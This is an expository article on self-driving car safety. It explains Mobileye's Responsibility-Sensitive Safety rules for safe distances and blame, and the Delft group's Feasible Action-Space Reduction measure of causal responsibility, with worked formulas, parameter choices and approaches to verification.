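# Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and Feasible Action-Space Reduction: measuring how one vehicle restricts another

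## Causal responsibility between vehicles and how it is measured

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules for driving, and Feasible Action-Space Reduction (FeAR) is a measure of how much one road user restricts another. RSS defines safe distances between vehicles, the response a vehicle must make once it no longer has a safe distance, and who is to blame if a collision follows. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. FeAR is the share of one road user's collision-free actions that a second road user's action takes away, compared with what the second was expected to do. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) at Delft University of Technology introduced it in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a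 Metric of Causal Responsibility*.

In an example from the Delft paper, a blue car enters an intersection aggressively, and an approaching yellow car slows down for it. A red car following the yellow one also has to slow down to avoid hitting it from behind. Nobody crashes, but a method for measuring causal responsibility still has to determine who is responsible for the red car's braking.

One can argue that any of the three drivers was responsible. The red driver reacted to the yellow car's braking. The blue car started the sequence, and if it had slowed down instead, the yellow driver could have sped up or slowed down as he liked. The red driver chose how closely to follow. Which answer is right depends on what "responsible" means and, less obviously, on what one imagines the blue and yellow cars doing instead.

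### Kinds of responsibility

George and colleagues list six meanings of "responsibility": moral responsibility, legal liability, blameworthiness, praiseworthiness, role responsibility (the duties that come with a position, such as a driver's) and causal responsibility. They study causal responsibility, which is how much difference an agent's action made to what happened, regardless of intention, knowledge or fault. An agent is any road user that chooses an action, such as a car, robot, cyclist or pedestrian.

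The yellow driver's braking clearly affected the red car, but hardly anyone would blame him for it, so the distinction is worth making. In a harder example from the same paper, an automated vehicle brakes abruptly because a child has walked onto the road, and the car behind runs into the vehicle. The braking is again a cause, but that doesn't settle whether the vehicle, its maker, the following driver or nobody is at fault.

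The Delft group treats causal responsibility as a precondition for other kinds of responsibility. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* that an agent with no causal influence cannot deserve praise or blame, or be morally responsible or legally liable. Causal influence is not enough for moral responsibility, which also depends on intention, knowledge and wrongdoing, as George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*. If that is right, a causal measure works best as a filter. The 2025 paper suggests running it over a large set of traffic recordings and passing the scenes with high values to people or other software that can examine what the drivers knew and what the law required.

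Backward-looking responsibility is responsibility for what an agent has already done, while forward-looking responsibility is what an agent considers when choosing what to do next. An investigator who replays the intersection scene knows that the blue car accelerated and that the yellow car gave way. When software plans the blue car's motion a second earlier, neither has happened yet, so it has to predict what the yellow driver will do before it can calculate how much a given move would restrict him. In this second case, the blue car is the ego vehicle, the usual name for whichever vehicle's planning or conduct is being studied.

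It is also ambiguous what an agent is responsible for. Most formal models attach responsibility to an outcome, typically a bad one such as a crash. The red car's braking isn't a crash, so such a model could assess it only if someone first specified "the red car brakes" as the outcome. FeAR attaches responsibility to the affected agent's trajectory, meaning its path and its speed along that path. The measure can therefore cover near misses and ordinary giving way, which make up most interactions between cars.

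### The counterfactual test and its missing piece

The standard way to test whether an action caused an outcome is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it. If it would not have, the action was pivotal. Philosophers and computer scientists call this a counterfactual test because it compares what happened with a case that did not occur.

If we apply the test informally to the intersection, we find more than one cause. Without the yellow car's braking, the red car would not have needed to brake. Without the blue car's aggressive entry, neither the yellow car nor the red car would have needed to brake. This result is reasonable because most events have several causes. The problem with the test is how to interpret "without".

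In the abstract examples for which theorists built the test, an agent can simply refrain, as when a committee member abstains or someone standing next to a switch leaves it alone. George and colleagues write that agents in traffic "cannot choose not to act", because a car that stands still occupies road that somebody else may need. Standing still is not always innocent, either. The 2025 paper contrasts a shopper who stops in a supermarket aisle to look at the shelves with a driver who stops in a fast lane. The test therefore needs a baseline action, because the question "what if the blue car had not done that?" has no answer until someone specifies what the car would have done instead.

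Researchers have filled the gap in several ways, and the choice affects the answer a good deal.

One way is to delete the vehicle. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes each object in turn from a scene in CARLA, a driving simulator, and looks at how the automated vehicle's driving changes. This is a reasonable way to find out which objects matter to the ego vehicle, which is the paper's purpose, but it is flawed as a test of responsibility. In the three-car example, deleting the yellow car puts the red car first in line at the intersection, where it may well have to brake for the blue car anyway. The test would then show that the yellow car made little difference, even though the red driver was responding to the yellow car's braking. Deletion also measures the effect of a vehicle's presence, when the question was about its conduct. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous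 Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) keeps the objects in place. It measures the average distance between the ego vehicle's positions in a reference plan and in a counterfactual one, and claims to pick up causal cues more accurately as a result.

Another baseline is the best the agent could have done. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, take two automated vehicles approaching a junction in snow. If neither brakes they crash. If the first brakes, there is a 0.2 chance that it slides on regardless; for the second the chance is 0.6. A crash happens only if both keep moving. Suppose neither brakes, so that a crash is certain. To divide up the responsibility, Mu and Najib ask how likely the crash would have been if one or both vehicles had done their best to prevent it:

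- Both brake: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.
- Only the second brakes: 0.6.
- Only the first brakes: 0.2.
- Neither brakes: 1.

They then average how much each vehicle's failure to brake adds to the crash risk when the other vehicle brakes and when it doesn't. This average is the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. The first vehicle's share is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64. The second's is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The vehicle with the better grip has the larger share because it was more likely to have stopped if it had braked. The two shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither vehicle, since the ice might have caused the crash even if both had braked.

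Mu and Najib are careful to say that they are not formalising moral responsibility, but their baseline is demanding. An agent can be assigned a share of causal responsibility for not taking the most preventive action available, even if it did just what everyone expects of a driver. The method also needs a specified bad outcome, which gives an odd result in the intersection scene. If the outcome to avoid is the red car's braking, the yellow car's best contribution is not to brake, even though it would then hit the blue car.

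### The expected action as a baseline

FeAR uses a third baseline, the action an agent is normally expected to take in the situation, which the Delft group calls the *move de rigueur*. If every agent makes its expected move, there must be no collisions. An agent that makes its expected move gets, by definition, a score of zero towards every other agent.

An agent's action space is the set of all actions it could take in a given time window, such as every combination of braking, accelerating and steering. An action is feasible if it leads to no collision, given what the other agents do. FeAR compares the feasible actions the red car has, given the yellow car's actual move, with those it would have had if the yellow car had made its expected move. In FeAR's terms, the yellow car is assertive towards the red car if its actual move leaves the red car fewer feasible actions, and courteous if it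 leaves more.

Whether the yellow car is assertive when it slows down depends on the baseline, meaning the move expected of it. If it is expected to keep its speed, slowing down takes options away from the red car behind, so the yellow car is assertive. If it is expected to stand still, slowing down but continuing to roll leaves the red car more room than expected, so the same manoeuvre is courteous. In a calculation with two cars in a lane, George and colleagues found that a slow move forward by the front car counted as courteous against a baseline of standing still and as assertive against a baseline of driving faster. The choice of baseline matters when reading the group's papers, because the 2023 and 2026 papers mostly take standing still as the expected move, while the 2025 paper mostly takes constant speed and direction.

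FeAR therefore depends on a prior judgement about proper driving, so it is not a purely causal quantity. George and colleagues want the measure to respond to norms. In 2025 they wrote that, from a legal point of view, the expected move can be regarded as non-culpable, and they called the design of acceptable expected moves an open challenge. Causal responsibility and fault are thus less sharply separated in practice than in their definitions, but they remain distinct because the calculation uses no information about what a driver knew or intended.

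The blue car raises a different difficulty. In ordinary reasoning, if it had held back, the yellow car would not have braked and the red car would have had its room. But FeAR replaces one agent's action and leaves the others unchanged, because it treats all the actions in the window as simultaneous. If the blue car's action is replaced with waiting, the yellow car still brakes, though it now has no reason to, and the red car is just as constrained as before. The blue car's individual score towards the red car should therefore come out at zero, unless the blue car itself gets in the red car's way.

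This is slightly surprising in the scene that motivates the measure, but it follows from a deliberate choice. Capturing the yellow driver's reaction would require a model of how drivers react, and the result would be only as good as that model. George and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't need one, so they limited it to a single instant and left out the history of the interaction. FeAR can measure how much the blue car restricted the yellow car and how much the yellow car restricted the red one, but readers must combine the two themselves to judge the blue car's effect on the red car.

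### What each method takes in and gives out

RSS takes as input the positions and speeds of two vehicles, the layout of their lanes, who has priority, a response time, and limits on how hard each vehicle may be assumed to accelerate and brake. Under the RSS proposal, regulators would set those limits. RSS then classifies the situation as safe or dangerous. If it is dangerous, RSS specifies a proper response, which is the braking or steering that each vehicle must carry out. If a collision happens, the party that failed to respond properly is responsible. This rule is based on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their acts could harm others.

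FeAR uses the state of the scene, the action each agent takes, the action each was expected to take, and a time window. It gives every ordered pair of agents a score between −1 and 1. If the red car would have had ten equally weighted feasible actions and the yellow car's move leaves it six, the yellow car's score towards it is 0.4. A score of 1 means the affected agent has no feasible actions left, and a negative score means it has gained some.

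RSS and FeAR can give different results for the blue car. Even if the yellow car has priority, RSS allows the blue car to enter as long as the yellow car can still stop in time, and since nobody crashes, there is no blame to assign. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a stricter reading of the duty of care, under which a careful driver's actions should not affect other road users at all, but reject it because a vehicle that drove like that would block traffic. FeAR measures the effect on others that this stricter reading would forbid. If the blue car was expected to wait and its entry removed some of the yellow car's options, the blue car gets a positive score whether or not there is a crash.

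In 2025 George and colleagues objected that RSS and similar approaches "do not explicitly consider causality", which they regard as an important condition for ascribing responsibility, especially in law. The objection is fair to the extent that RSS considers causality only implicitly. RSS aims for a vehicle that will never be part of the cause of an accident, but it identifies the responsible party by checking conduct against a rule and does not compute what would have happened if that conduct had been different.

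RSS still implies a counterfactual. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove, for roads where all lanes share the same geometry, that no collisions occur if every car responds properly. So when two cars on such a road collide and only one of them broke the rules, its compliance would have prevented the crash. When both broke the rules, the proof doesn't establish whose breach made a difference or how large that difference was. It also doesn't cover the red car, which braked and hit nothing but lost some of its options because of another car's driving. RSS is best described as a rule system that assigns blame, and the label "causal responsibility metric" fits FeAR more strictly.

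## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: safe distances, required responses and blame

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built RSS from five common-sense rules of driving:

1. Don't run into the car ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take extra care where visibility is poor.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, do so.

Even a careful driver who follows these rules can be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway, with other cars on all sides, can do nothing if one of them swerves into it, and a driver can avoid such positions only by staying off the road. RSS therefore aims only for a car that never causes an accident and that allows for reasonable mistakes by others. It defines what is reasonable by setting limits on how hard a road user may brake, accelerate or move sideways. Each driver must keep within these limits and may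 rely on others to do the same. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, compares the limits to contracts between road users.

Hasuo also describes an RSS rule as pairing a condition, which a car can check from present positions and speeds, with a response that keeps the car safe if it starts while the condition still holds. The car only has to compare the present gap with a calculated minimum, not forecast what everyone will do over the next ten seconds.

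### The safe following distance

The simplest case is a single lane with one car behind another, both moving forward. The rear car needs enough room to stop if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The calculation uses six quantities:

- v is the speed of the rear car.
- u is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the response time, from the moment the front car brakes to the moment the rear car starts braking.
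- a is the greatest acceleration the rear car may have during the response time.
- b is the rear car's guaranteed braking, meaning the least it will apply once it has responded.
- B is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

In the worst case, the rear car is accelerating at the full rate a when the front car brakes. It covers vρ + ½aρ² during the response time, and its speed rises to v + aρ. It then brakes at b and covers another (v + aρ)²/2b before it stops. The front car covers u²/2B before it stops, which gives the rear car that much extra room. The safe distance d is what the rear car covers minus what the front car covers, or zero if the result is negative:

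d = max{0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B}

This is the formula in the 2017 paper, which writes a, b and B as a_max,accel, a_min,brake and a_max,brake. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) rederived it by comparing stopping distances and confirmed it for common situations. Intel funded their study while testing RSS in a fleet it ran with Mobileye.

Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the response time is 0.5 s. The rear car may accelerate at 3 m/s² during the response time, its guaranteed braking is 4 m/s², and the front car's hardest braking is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.4 m during the response time and reaches 31.5 m/s. It needs another 124.0 m to stop, while the front car needs 56.3 m. The safe distance is 15.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, or about 83 m.

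If the guaranteed braking is 8 m/s² instead, the rear car stops in 62.0 m after responding, and the safe distance falls to about 21 m. A gap of 50 m is therefore safe with this value but dangerous with the previous one, although the cars, their speeds and the road are the same.

The higher value of b allows normal traffic, but it commits the rear car to harder braking. A car with b set to 8 m/s² must brake at least that hard whenever it loses its safe distance, even by a little, and must be able to do so on any surface it drives on. It also must not brake harder than B, because the car behind it relies on nobody exceeding that limit. If b and B are both 8 m/s², the car must brake at exactly 8 m/s² to meet both obligations.

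Raising B from 8 to 12 m/s² in the first example lengthens the safe distance from 83 m to 102 m. If B is infinite, the rear car must treat the front car as already standing still, and the distance becomes 139 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. With a high B, the assumptions rarely fail, but traffic can't flow normally.

In a passage about hidden obstacles, the RSS paper considers requiring every car to keep its full stopping distance from the car ahead, which is 45 m at 30 m/s with braking of 10 m/s². It rejects this because highway drivers commonly leave much less. However, with guaranteed braking of 4 m/s², the ordinary RSS following rule already requires 83 m at the same speed. RSS can permit the gaps common on highways only if regulators let vehicles guarantee much harder braking.

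### Lateral distance and the start of danger

Cars never hold a perfectly straight line, so RSS ignores sideways wobbles within a small margin, μ. For two cars side by side, it assumes that both accelerate towards each other for the response time and then brake their sideways movement to zero. A car that is already drifting towards its neighbour at speed w will cover

s = wρ + ½a′ρ² + (w + a′ρ)²/2b′

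where a′ is the greatest sideways acceleration and b′ the least sideways braking. The safe lateral distance is μ plus the value of s for each of the two cars.

Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which explains the starting values in Intel's RSS software library, applies this to ordinary lanes. A car 2 m wide in the middle of a 3 m lane has half a metre on each side. With a response time of 2 s, a sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s² and sideways braking of 0.8 m/s², it drifts 0.4 m before responding and 0.1 m while braking, so it just reaches the line. Intel chose these values so that two cars in neighbouring lanes could pass each other without a conflict.

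Two such cars have 1.0 m between them, but with Intel's 10 cm margin they need 1.1 m if both take 2 s to respond. They have enough room only if one of them is an automated car that responds in 1 s, which reduces the required gap to about 0.7 m.

Two cars can collide only if they are too close both longitudinally and laterally, so RSS classifies a situation as dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. In normal traffic, one of the two distances is often unsafe. A car following another in the same lane has no safe lateral distance, and two cars travelling side by side have no safe longitudinal distance. The danger begins when the remaining safe distance also becomes unsafe, a moment the 2017 paper calls the danger threshold time. What each car must do depends on which distance became unsafe last.

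When a car drifts into the lane of a car right beside it, the longitudinal distance is already unsafe and the lateral distance becomes unsafe last, so the required response is to stop moving sideways. The car that stayed in its lane is already complying, and if they crash, the drifting car is to blame. If the first car instead moves over well ahead of the other and only later slows down, the longitudinal distance becomes unsafe last, so the car behind must brake. RSS thus distinguishes reckless cutting in from an ordinary lane change without defining recklessness.

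### The proper response

A rear car that loses its safe distance may do anything during the response time as long as it doesn't accelerate faster than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again. If it stops while the situation is still dangerous, it must not start moving again until the danger has passed. The front car only has to avoid braking harder than B. When the cars are responding to an unsafe lateral distance, both must limit their sideways acceleration and, after the response time, stop moving towards each other.

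If two cars are driving towards each other in one lane, both must brake, and the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances. The car going the wrong way must brake harder, at a rate of at least 4 m/s² in Intel's starting values, compared with at least 3 m/s² for the car going the right way.

The fifth rule applies when a driver is responding properly but can see that someone else isn't. The car predicts that the other car will keep its present acceleration, or stop if it is braking, and then looks for a manoeuvre that avoids the collision and ends the danger. If a legal manoeuvre exists, the car must carry it out, which is the nearest RSS comes to a positive duty towards others. A legal manoeuvre must stay within the same limits on acceleration and braking and begin with a proper response to everyone else nearby. RSS therefore forbids a car from escaping one crash by swerving into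 a neighbour who has done nothing wrong.

### Junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users

At junctions, lane-based distances give strange results. Seen from the main road, a car approaching on a side road is moving sideways at high speed, so a car on the main road would have to slow down for it even with priority. RSS deals with this by treating two cars on crossing routes as safely apart if one of these conditions holds:

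- The car without priority could still stop before entering the other car's route, even if it accelerated throughout its response time.
- One car is ahead, and the other could stay behind it if the leading car braked as hard as the limits allow.
- The two cars could not reach the same point at the same time.

Once none of these conditions holds, the cars' duties depend on which condition held last. If the car without priority could have stopped before entering, it must brake and the other car may drive on. If one car was safely ahead, it may drive on and the car behind must brake, regardless of which had priority. This is why the blue car in the intersection scene may enter ahead of the yellow car. If the cars were safe only because they could not reach the same point at the same time, both must brake.

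A green light gives a driver priority, but a driver who has room to stop must still do so if another car has run a red light and is stuck in the junction.

RSS applies the same scheme to pedestrians, with different parameter values. With a response time of 0.5 s and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², someone standing in a residential street could move 0.5 m before stopping. A car there must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around her. If she is waiting at a crossing and her light is red, the driver may assume that she will stay on the pavement. If she steps out anyway, the driver must brake if the car is still at a safe distance. If the car is already closer than that and hits her, RSS doesn't hold the driver responsible.

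Hidden road users are harder to handle, because a driver can enter a dangerous situation without knowing it. RSS lets drivers rule out some possibilities as unreasonable, such as a situation that could only have come about through someone's improper driving, or a hidden vehicle driving above a set speed. That speed depends on the place and on who has priority. If drivers had to allow for a vehicle in every hidden spot moving at the worst possible speed, they could never pull out from behind a building, because a fast enough vehicle could always reach them.

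The same assumption covers hidden pedestrians, so a driver may assume that nobody behind a parked car is about to run out. Koopman and colleagues agree that treating every parked car as if it hid a child would bring traffic to a standstill, but they would adjust the assumption to the evidence. If a ball rolls into the street, the car should slow to a very low speed because a child may follow.

### The argument that nobody collides

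The proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that full compliance leads to "utopia", their word for a world without accidents, is an induction over time. It takes any pair of cars and shows that they stay apart from one safe moment to the next. For a road whose lanes all share the same geometry, it goes like this:

1. The cars begin in a safe situation. A stationary car may not set off into danger, so the situation is still safe when the first car starts to move.
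2. While the situation remains safe, the cars can't collide, because a collision requires both distances to be unsafe.
3. When the situation becomes dangerous, the cars were at a safe distance an instant before. By definition, that distance is long enough for a proper response to prevent contact even if the other car does the worst the limits allow. The cars therefore don't collide before the danger ends or they stop closing on each other.
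4. If the situation becomes safe again, the argument starts over from step 2. If it never does, the cars stay apart without closing the gap.
5. Each car can meet its duties to all the others at once. In a single lane, every other car sets an upper limit on its acceleration, and keeping to the lowest limit satisfies them all.

Most of the mathematics is in step 3. For a car following another, the proof must show that it is enough to check the gap at the beginning and at the end. If the front car can brake harder than the rear car's guaranteed rate, then once the front car is slower it stays slower, and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both are at rest. Hasuo goes through the possible cases one by one and calls the assumption that b is smaller than B "crucial".

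Without it, the formula can give too short a safe distance, as Koopman and colleagues found. Suppose the rear car has the better brakes, with b at 8 m/s² and B at 4 m/s², and the other values are those of the first example. The formula then gives a safe distance of zero because the rear car needs 35 m less than the front car to stop. But the rear car is still closing in during its response time and for a moment afterwards. The correction that Koopman and colleagues propose gives a safe distance of about 2.4 m. Without that gap, the rear car would hit the front car, even though the formula has it stopping behind the front car.

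This problem is small in practice because it arises only if someone sets the limits to suit particular vehicles. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) allows for this by describing maximum braking as vehicle-specific. Intel uses one set of limits for all vehicles, with b below B, and a front car that brakes more weakly than B only leaves the rear car more room.

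Step 5 restricts what RSS can require of drivers. RSS never requires a driver to make room for someone behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring a front car to speed up a little when another car approaches quickly from behind. They rejected this rule because a car could then have to accelerate for the car behind it and brake for the car in front at the same time. Resolving such conflicts would mean considering all the vehicles together, which takes more computation and needs a different kind of proof.

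The paper states that the same argument works for junctions but does not write it out in full. For hidden road users, it adds another induction, over the distance between two road users. If a third road user blocks the view between them and is responding properly to both, neither can be in a situation that the other was entitled to rule out. Both therefore behave as they would if they could see each other. Hasuo wrote in 2022 that the logical foundations of RSS and its formalisation were still largely unexplored.

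### How RSS assigns blame

Under RSS, whoever failed to make the proper response is to blame for a crash. If nothing was hidden, the no-collision argument implies that at least one of the two parties in any crash failed to make that response.

Responsibility depends on how each party behaved once the danger began, not on who ran into whom. If two cars are climbing a hill slowly and the front one rolls back into the rear one, the front car is responsible. Pedestrians can be responsible too, even on residential roads, where the 2017 paper gives them priority. If a car enters a runner's path at a safe distance and he keeps running and hits it, the paper assigns the responsibility to him.

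When a driver hits an obstacle that another vehicle had hidden, there may be nobody to blame. For example, a driver is following a van at a safe distance when the van swerves at the last moment around a stopped car. The driver has no room to swerve and hits the stopped car. He isn't responsible, because he was entitled to assume that the van was responding properly to whatever was in front of it. The van did not respond properly, but it wasn't part of the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it is unclear whether one can blame it. This is awkward for a theory of responsibility, because the van's late swerve plainly contributed to the crash.

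Responsibility in RSS is also all or nothing. If the required braking is 4 m/s², the definition treats a driver who brakes at 3.9 m/s² the same as one who doesn't brake at all, because both have failed to comply.

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses RSS only as a secondary check when attributing responsibility. To check who was responsible in a computer-generated conflict, it keeps one vehicle's path fixed and replaces the tested vehicle's response with that of a reference driver. Its main reference is a model that adjusts how hard it brakes to the risk, preferred over RSS partly on the grounds that this is closer to real driving than a switch between safe and unsafe. It also runs RSS and another model to see whether the attribution changes with the choice of reference.

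The step from the mathematics to blame is less rigorous than the no-collision proof. Hasuo states as a theorem that a proper response respects the five rules, but adds that it isn't strictly a theorem, because nobody has defined the rules formally. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* likewise describes "dangerous situations", "proper response" and "blame" as still open to interpretation, and offers RSS as a starting point for discussion between industry, regulators and the public. The formulas establish who broke the rules, but society still has to accept breaking them as the basis for blame.

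### Choosing the limits

The proof assumes that every car stays within the limits, and Koopman and colleagues list many ways this can fail. A boulder falling onto the road could stop the front car faster than any brakes would. Most vehicles aren't designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but better tyres or upgraded brakes let some exceed that. The rear car may also brake less hard than assumed, because brakes overheat, get wet and wear out. Even on the same stretch of road, the front car may be on cleared tarmac while the rear car, slightly to one side, is on ice.

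Planning for the worst of all these conditions gives impractically long distances. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s and acceleration of up to 0.3 g. The distances range from 1.4 m, for a rear car with excellent brakes behind a front car with very poor ones, to 727 m, for a rear car on ice behind a front car that can brake harder than 1 g. In more ordinary conditions, where the rear car can brake at 0.5 g or more and the front car brakes at no more than 0.7 g, the safe distance is 39 m.

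Their remedy is to divide the conditions in which a vehicle may operate into many small regions, such as dry flat roads or icy hills, each with its own limits and its own proof. The car then estimates which region it is in and keeps the corresponding distance. This allows short gaps on dry roads while preserving the proof of safety. They acknowledge that uncertainty remains, but it is now concentrated in whether the car has picked the right region. If the car mistakes an icy road for a dry one, it will keep a distance that was proved safe only for dry roads.

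Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already suggested that regulators set different limits for robotic and human drivers and for wet or icy roads. A car that keeps within the limits can then drive on reasonable assumptions, and one that exceeds them is at fault. Such limits are better at assigning blame than at preventing crashes. If a regulation caps braking at 8 m/s², a driver who brakes at 12 m/s² is responsible for the crash behind him, but the crash still happens. There are also good reasons not to impose such a cap. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s² and doubts that holding them below that would be possible or tolerable. Koopman and colleagues add that too strict a limit would make other collisions more common, including single-car crashes.

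In the meantime, developers pick their own values. Intel took its braking limits of 4 and 8 m/s² from a rule of thumb in German driving schools. It assumes a response time of 1 s for the automated car and 2 s for everyone else, since the car may not be able to tell whether another vehicle has a human driver. The results below use the following-distance formula with several sets of values and both cars at 30 m/s.

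| Source of the values | Response time (s) | Acceleration a (m/s²) | Guaranteed braking b (m/s²) | Front car's hardest braking B (m/s²) | Safe distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example above | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 83 |
| Same, with stronger guaranteed braking | 0.5 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 21 |
| Example quoted by Hasuo | 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 70 |
| Intel, automated car behind | 1 | 3.5 | 4 | 8 | 116 |
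| Intel, human driver behind | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 8 | 182 |

According to Intel, German drivers commonly keep a distance in metres of half their speed in km/h, which is 54 m at 108 km/h. An automated car with Intel's starting values would have to leave more than twice as much. One reason is the assumption that the rear car might be accelerating when the front car brakes. At 50 km/h with a 2 s response time, Intel found that allowing for about 4 m/s² of acceleration doubles the safe distance from 40 m to 80 m. Intel suggests letting cars assume that nobody accelerates past the speed limit, but it decided against shortening the distance for a car that doesn't intend to accelerate, partly because the car might speed up unintentionally, for example on a slope.

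Other researchers have used recordings of real traffic. In *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, Huang, Elli and colleagues propose a method for fitting RSS to recordings of people's everyday driving (naturalistic data). The Institute of Automated Mobility (IAM) in Arizona has a project to find and validate representative values for safety metrics in existing American recordings, described in its *Naturalistic Driving Behavior*. Much of the calibration work cited in *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), a motion planner based on RSS, covers one car following another, including a study of parameters on German highways.

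*SafeCast* (2025) predicts how nearby vehicles will move. It sets the response time on highways at 0.8 s, which would lengthen the 83 m safe distance in the first example to 100 m, and estimates acceleration and braking limits from data instead of using constants. Its sideways margin on highways is 1.0 m, ten times Intel's. In the 3 m lanes of Intel's example, that margin alone would fill the space between two cars.

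*SafeCast* presents fitting as a way to make the model more realistic and less conservative, and it probably does both. But the proof holds only if nobody exceeds the model's limits, and recordings only show how people have driven. If the value of B comes from the hardest braking on record, the gaps will be longer than most drivers leave. If it comes from typical braking, the gaps will look natural, but the guarantee will fail whenever somebody brakes harder than usual, which is when it matters most. More data would inform this choice, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

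### Perception errors and drivers who don't know the rules

RSS also assumes that a car has accurate measurements of where everything is and how fast it is moving. Koopman and colleagues point out that every sensor has some chance, however small, of producing a run of badly wrong measurements, so no proof about a real vehicle can be perfect.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that sensing mistakes can cause crashes, and aim to limit dangerous mistakes to one per billion hours of driving. A mistake can be a miss, where the car overlooks a dangerous situation, or a ghost, where it sees danger that isn't there and may brake hard in front of someone. Testing a complete system to that standard would take about a billion hours of recordings. They propose building three independent sensing systems and following the majority. If each system has a probability p of a miss and the same probability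 of a ghost, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most 6cp², where c allows for the systems' tendency to fail together. If failures are independent, c is 1, and a p of one in 100,000 gives at most 0.6 mistakes per billion. Each system then needs only about 100,000 hours of test data.

The weak point is c. If two systems fail together twice as often as chance would predict, the bound rises to 1.2 per billion and misses the target. The paper gives reasons to expect near-independence. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. Fog and snow affect both cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), but cameras tend to miss objects, while lidar tends to report ones that don't exist. These arguments about how sensors work are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure c.

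Whether other drivers need to know the RSS rules depends on the situation. A car following another is safe as long as the car in front doesn't brake harder than B or roll backwards, and the lead driver can meet those conditions without knowing any rules. When someone cuts in from the side, though, the car that holds its lane depends on the other driver to stop. If he doesn't, it can rely only on the fifth rule, and there may be no legal manoeuvre left. For this reason, Hasuo considers it unrealistic to expect a world without accidents, and thinks the rules are valuable in such cases because they identify who is liable.

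For such drivers, the car can apply the rules on their behalf. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) propose a driver-assistance system that leaves a human in charge but brakes whenever the distance to the car ahead becomes unsafe. They contrast it with automatic emergency braking, which typically acts when a collision is one or two seconds away if both cars hold their current speeds. If a car travelling at 10 m/s follows one at 9.99 m/s, a system with a two-second threshold would not react until the gap was 2 cm. An RSS-based system would react much sooner because its safe distance allows for sudden braking by the front car.

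Sudden hard braking would itself be dangerous, so the generalised safe distance allows for any pair of braking patterns. A gap is safe if the cars would stop without touching when each follows its own pattern. The system can then increase its braking gradually, as long as it starts early enough. Gentle braking also makes false alarms less harmful, so designers can make the system more sensitive and keep it active at high speed.

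Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that such a system would prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes. For comparison, they cite a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in which cars with existing collision warning and emergency braking had 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries. The 99% is a projection from what existing sensors can do, so it isn't directly comparable with the 64%, which comes from crash records. For crashes of all types, they again estimate that the system would prevent 99% or more, assuming that equipment and software would fail in fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous situations. That estimate also depends on every vehicle complying with RSS, although their design lets drivers switch the system off.

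## Checking a self-driving system against Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A driver-assistance system that brakes whenever the following distance becomes unsafe is checking a human driver against RSS as he drives. Engineers can check self-driving software in the same way, and they can also do it before or after a drive:

- Before a car drives, they can write the rules and the cars' motion as a mathematical model and prove that no permitted behaviour ends in a collision.
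- While it drives, a monitor can compare the gap with the safe distance at every time step and take control when the gap is about to become too short.
- After a real or simulated drive, an analyst can go through the recording and calculate how far the car was inside or outside the rules at each moment.

All three depend on what it means for a whole drive to comply with RSS. Hasuo defines a drive as compliant if, at every moment, either the condition of some rule holds or the car is carrying out a rule's proper response that it began while that rule's condition still held. He proves that a compliant drive contains no collision if each rule is safe on its own. If a car reacts so late that it has lost the safe distance before it starts braking, it doesn't comply, however hard it brakes.

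Hasuo gives two reasons why it is much harder to prove that a real self-driving car will always comply. The software relies on numerical optimisation and machine learning, which are very hard to reason about mathematically. The rules would also have to cover every traffic scenario, and each rule needs its own proof. Researchers have therefore proved individual rules safe and used them to supervise the driving software, because they can prove very little about the software itself.

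### Proving the rules safe

The early proofs for RSS were written by hand, and Hasuo warned in 2022 that people make mistakes in such proofs, especially for complicated scenarios. An earlier study had found no fully automatic tool that suited the problem. Hasuo recommended theorem provers, which are programs that check each step of a proof, and particularly those that a person can guide, such as KeYmaera X.

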